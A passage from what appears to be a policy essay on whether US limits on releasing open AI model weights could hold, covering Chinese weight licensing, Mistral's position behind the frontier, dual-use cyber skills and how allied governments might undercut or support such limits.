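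Beijing might also divide US allies by licensing model weights to chosen foreign partners. A Spanish company could receive a model that Beijing refused to a German or Japanese one. An ally might then hesitate to join American chip controls for fear that its companies would lose their licences.

### Where allies could defeat an American limit

As long as Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, a weaker European model makes little difference. If they stop, the success of any limit on open weights could depend on what Mistral, the French developer, chooses to release.

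Mistral's Large 4 preview appeared nearly three months after Kimi K3 and scored lower. If Kimi K3 was about six months behind the best American models, as thezvi guessed, Mistral is roughly nine months behind them, or more. In the earlier example with invented values, an American limit produced a net gain of ten units if nobody else published equal weights for 18 months. If Mistral published them after nine months, the gain would be only one unit.

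Mistral may be closer than that in cyber ability. Moonshot and Tencent say they removed attack material from their models' training, while Mistral used the last three weeks of Large 4's training partly to improve its cyber defence. Many defensive skills also help attackers, so an American limit on hacking ability would have to start above what Large 4 can do, and Mistral's next model could exceed that limit.

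Allied governments could also undermine a US limit without publishing anything themselves. A host in Canada could distribute weights that American sites had to remove. An American developer might move its release to a European subsidiary, unless the law covered subsidiaries.

Agreement looks possible on the most dangerous abilities. Macron has said that AI models should be audited and certified before release, roughly as toys are. The AI Act already requires Mistral to reduce serious risks if its model is in the systemic-risk category, so the Commission might be able to oppose a dangerous release without a new law. But France is unlikely to restrain the one European company near the frontier while Washington reserves models such as Mythos 5 for American institutions. The obvious offer in return is access for allied defenders, which Washington could propose now, before a Chinese withdrawal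 from open release makes Mistral's cooperation more valuable.
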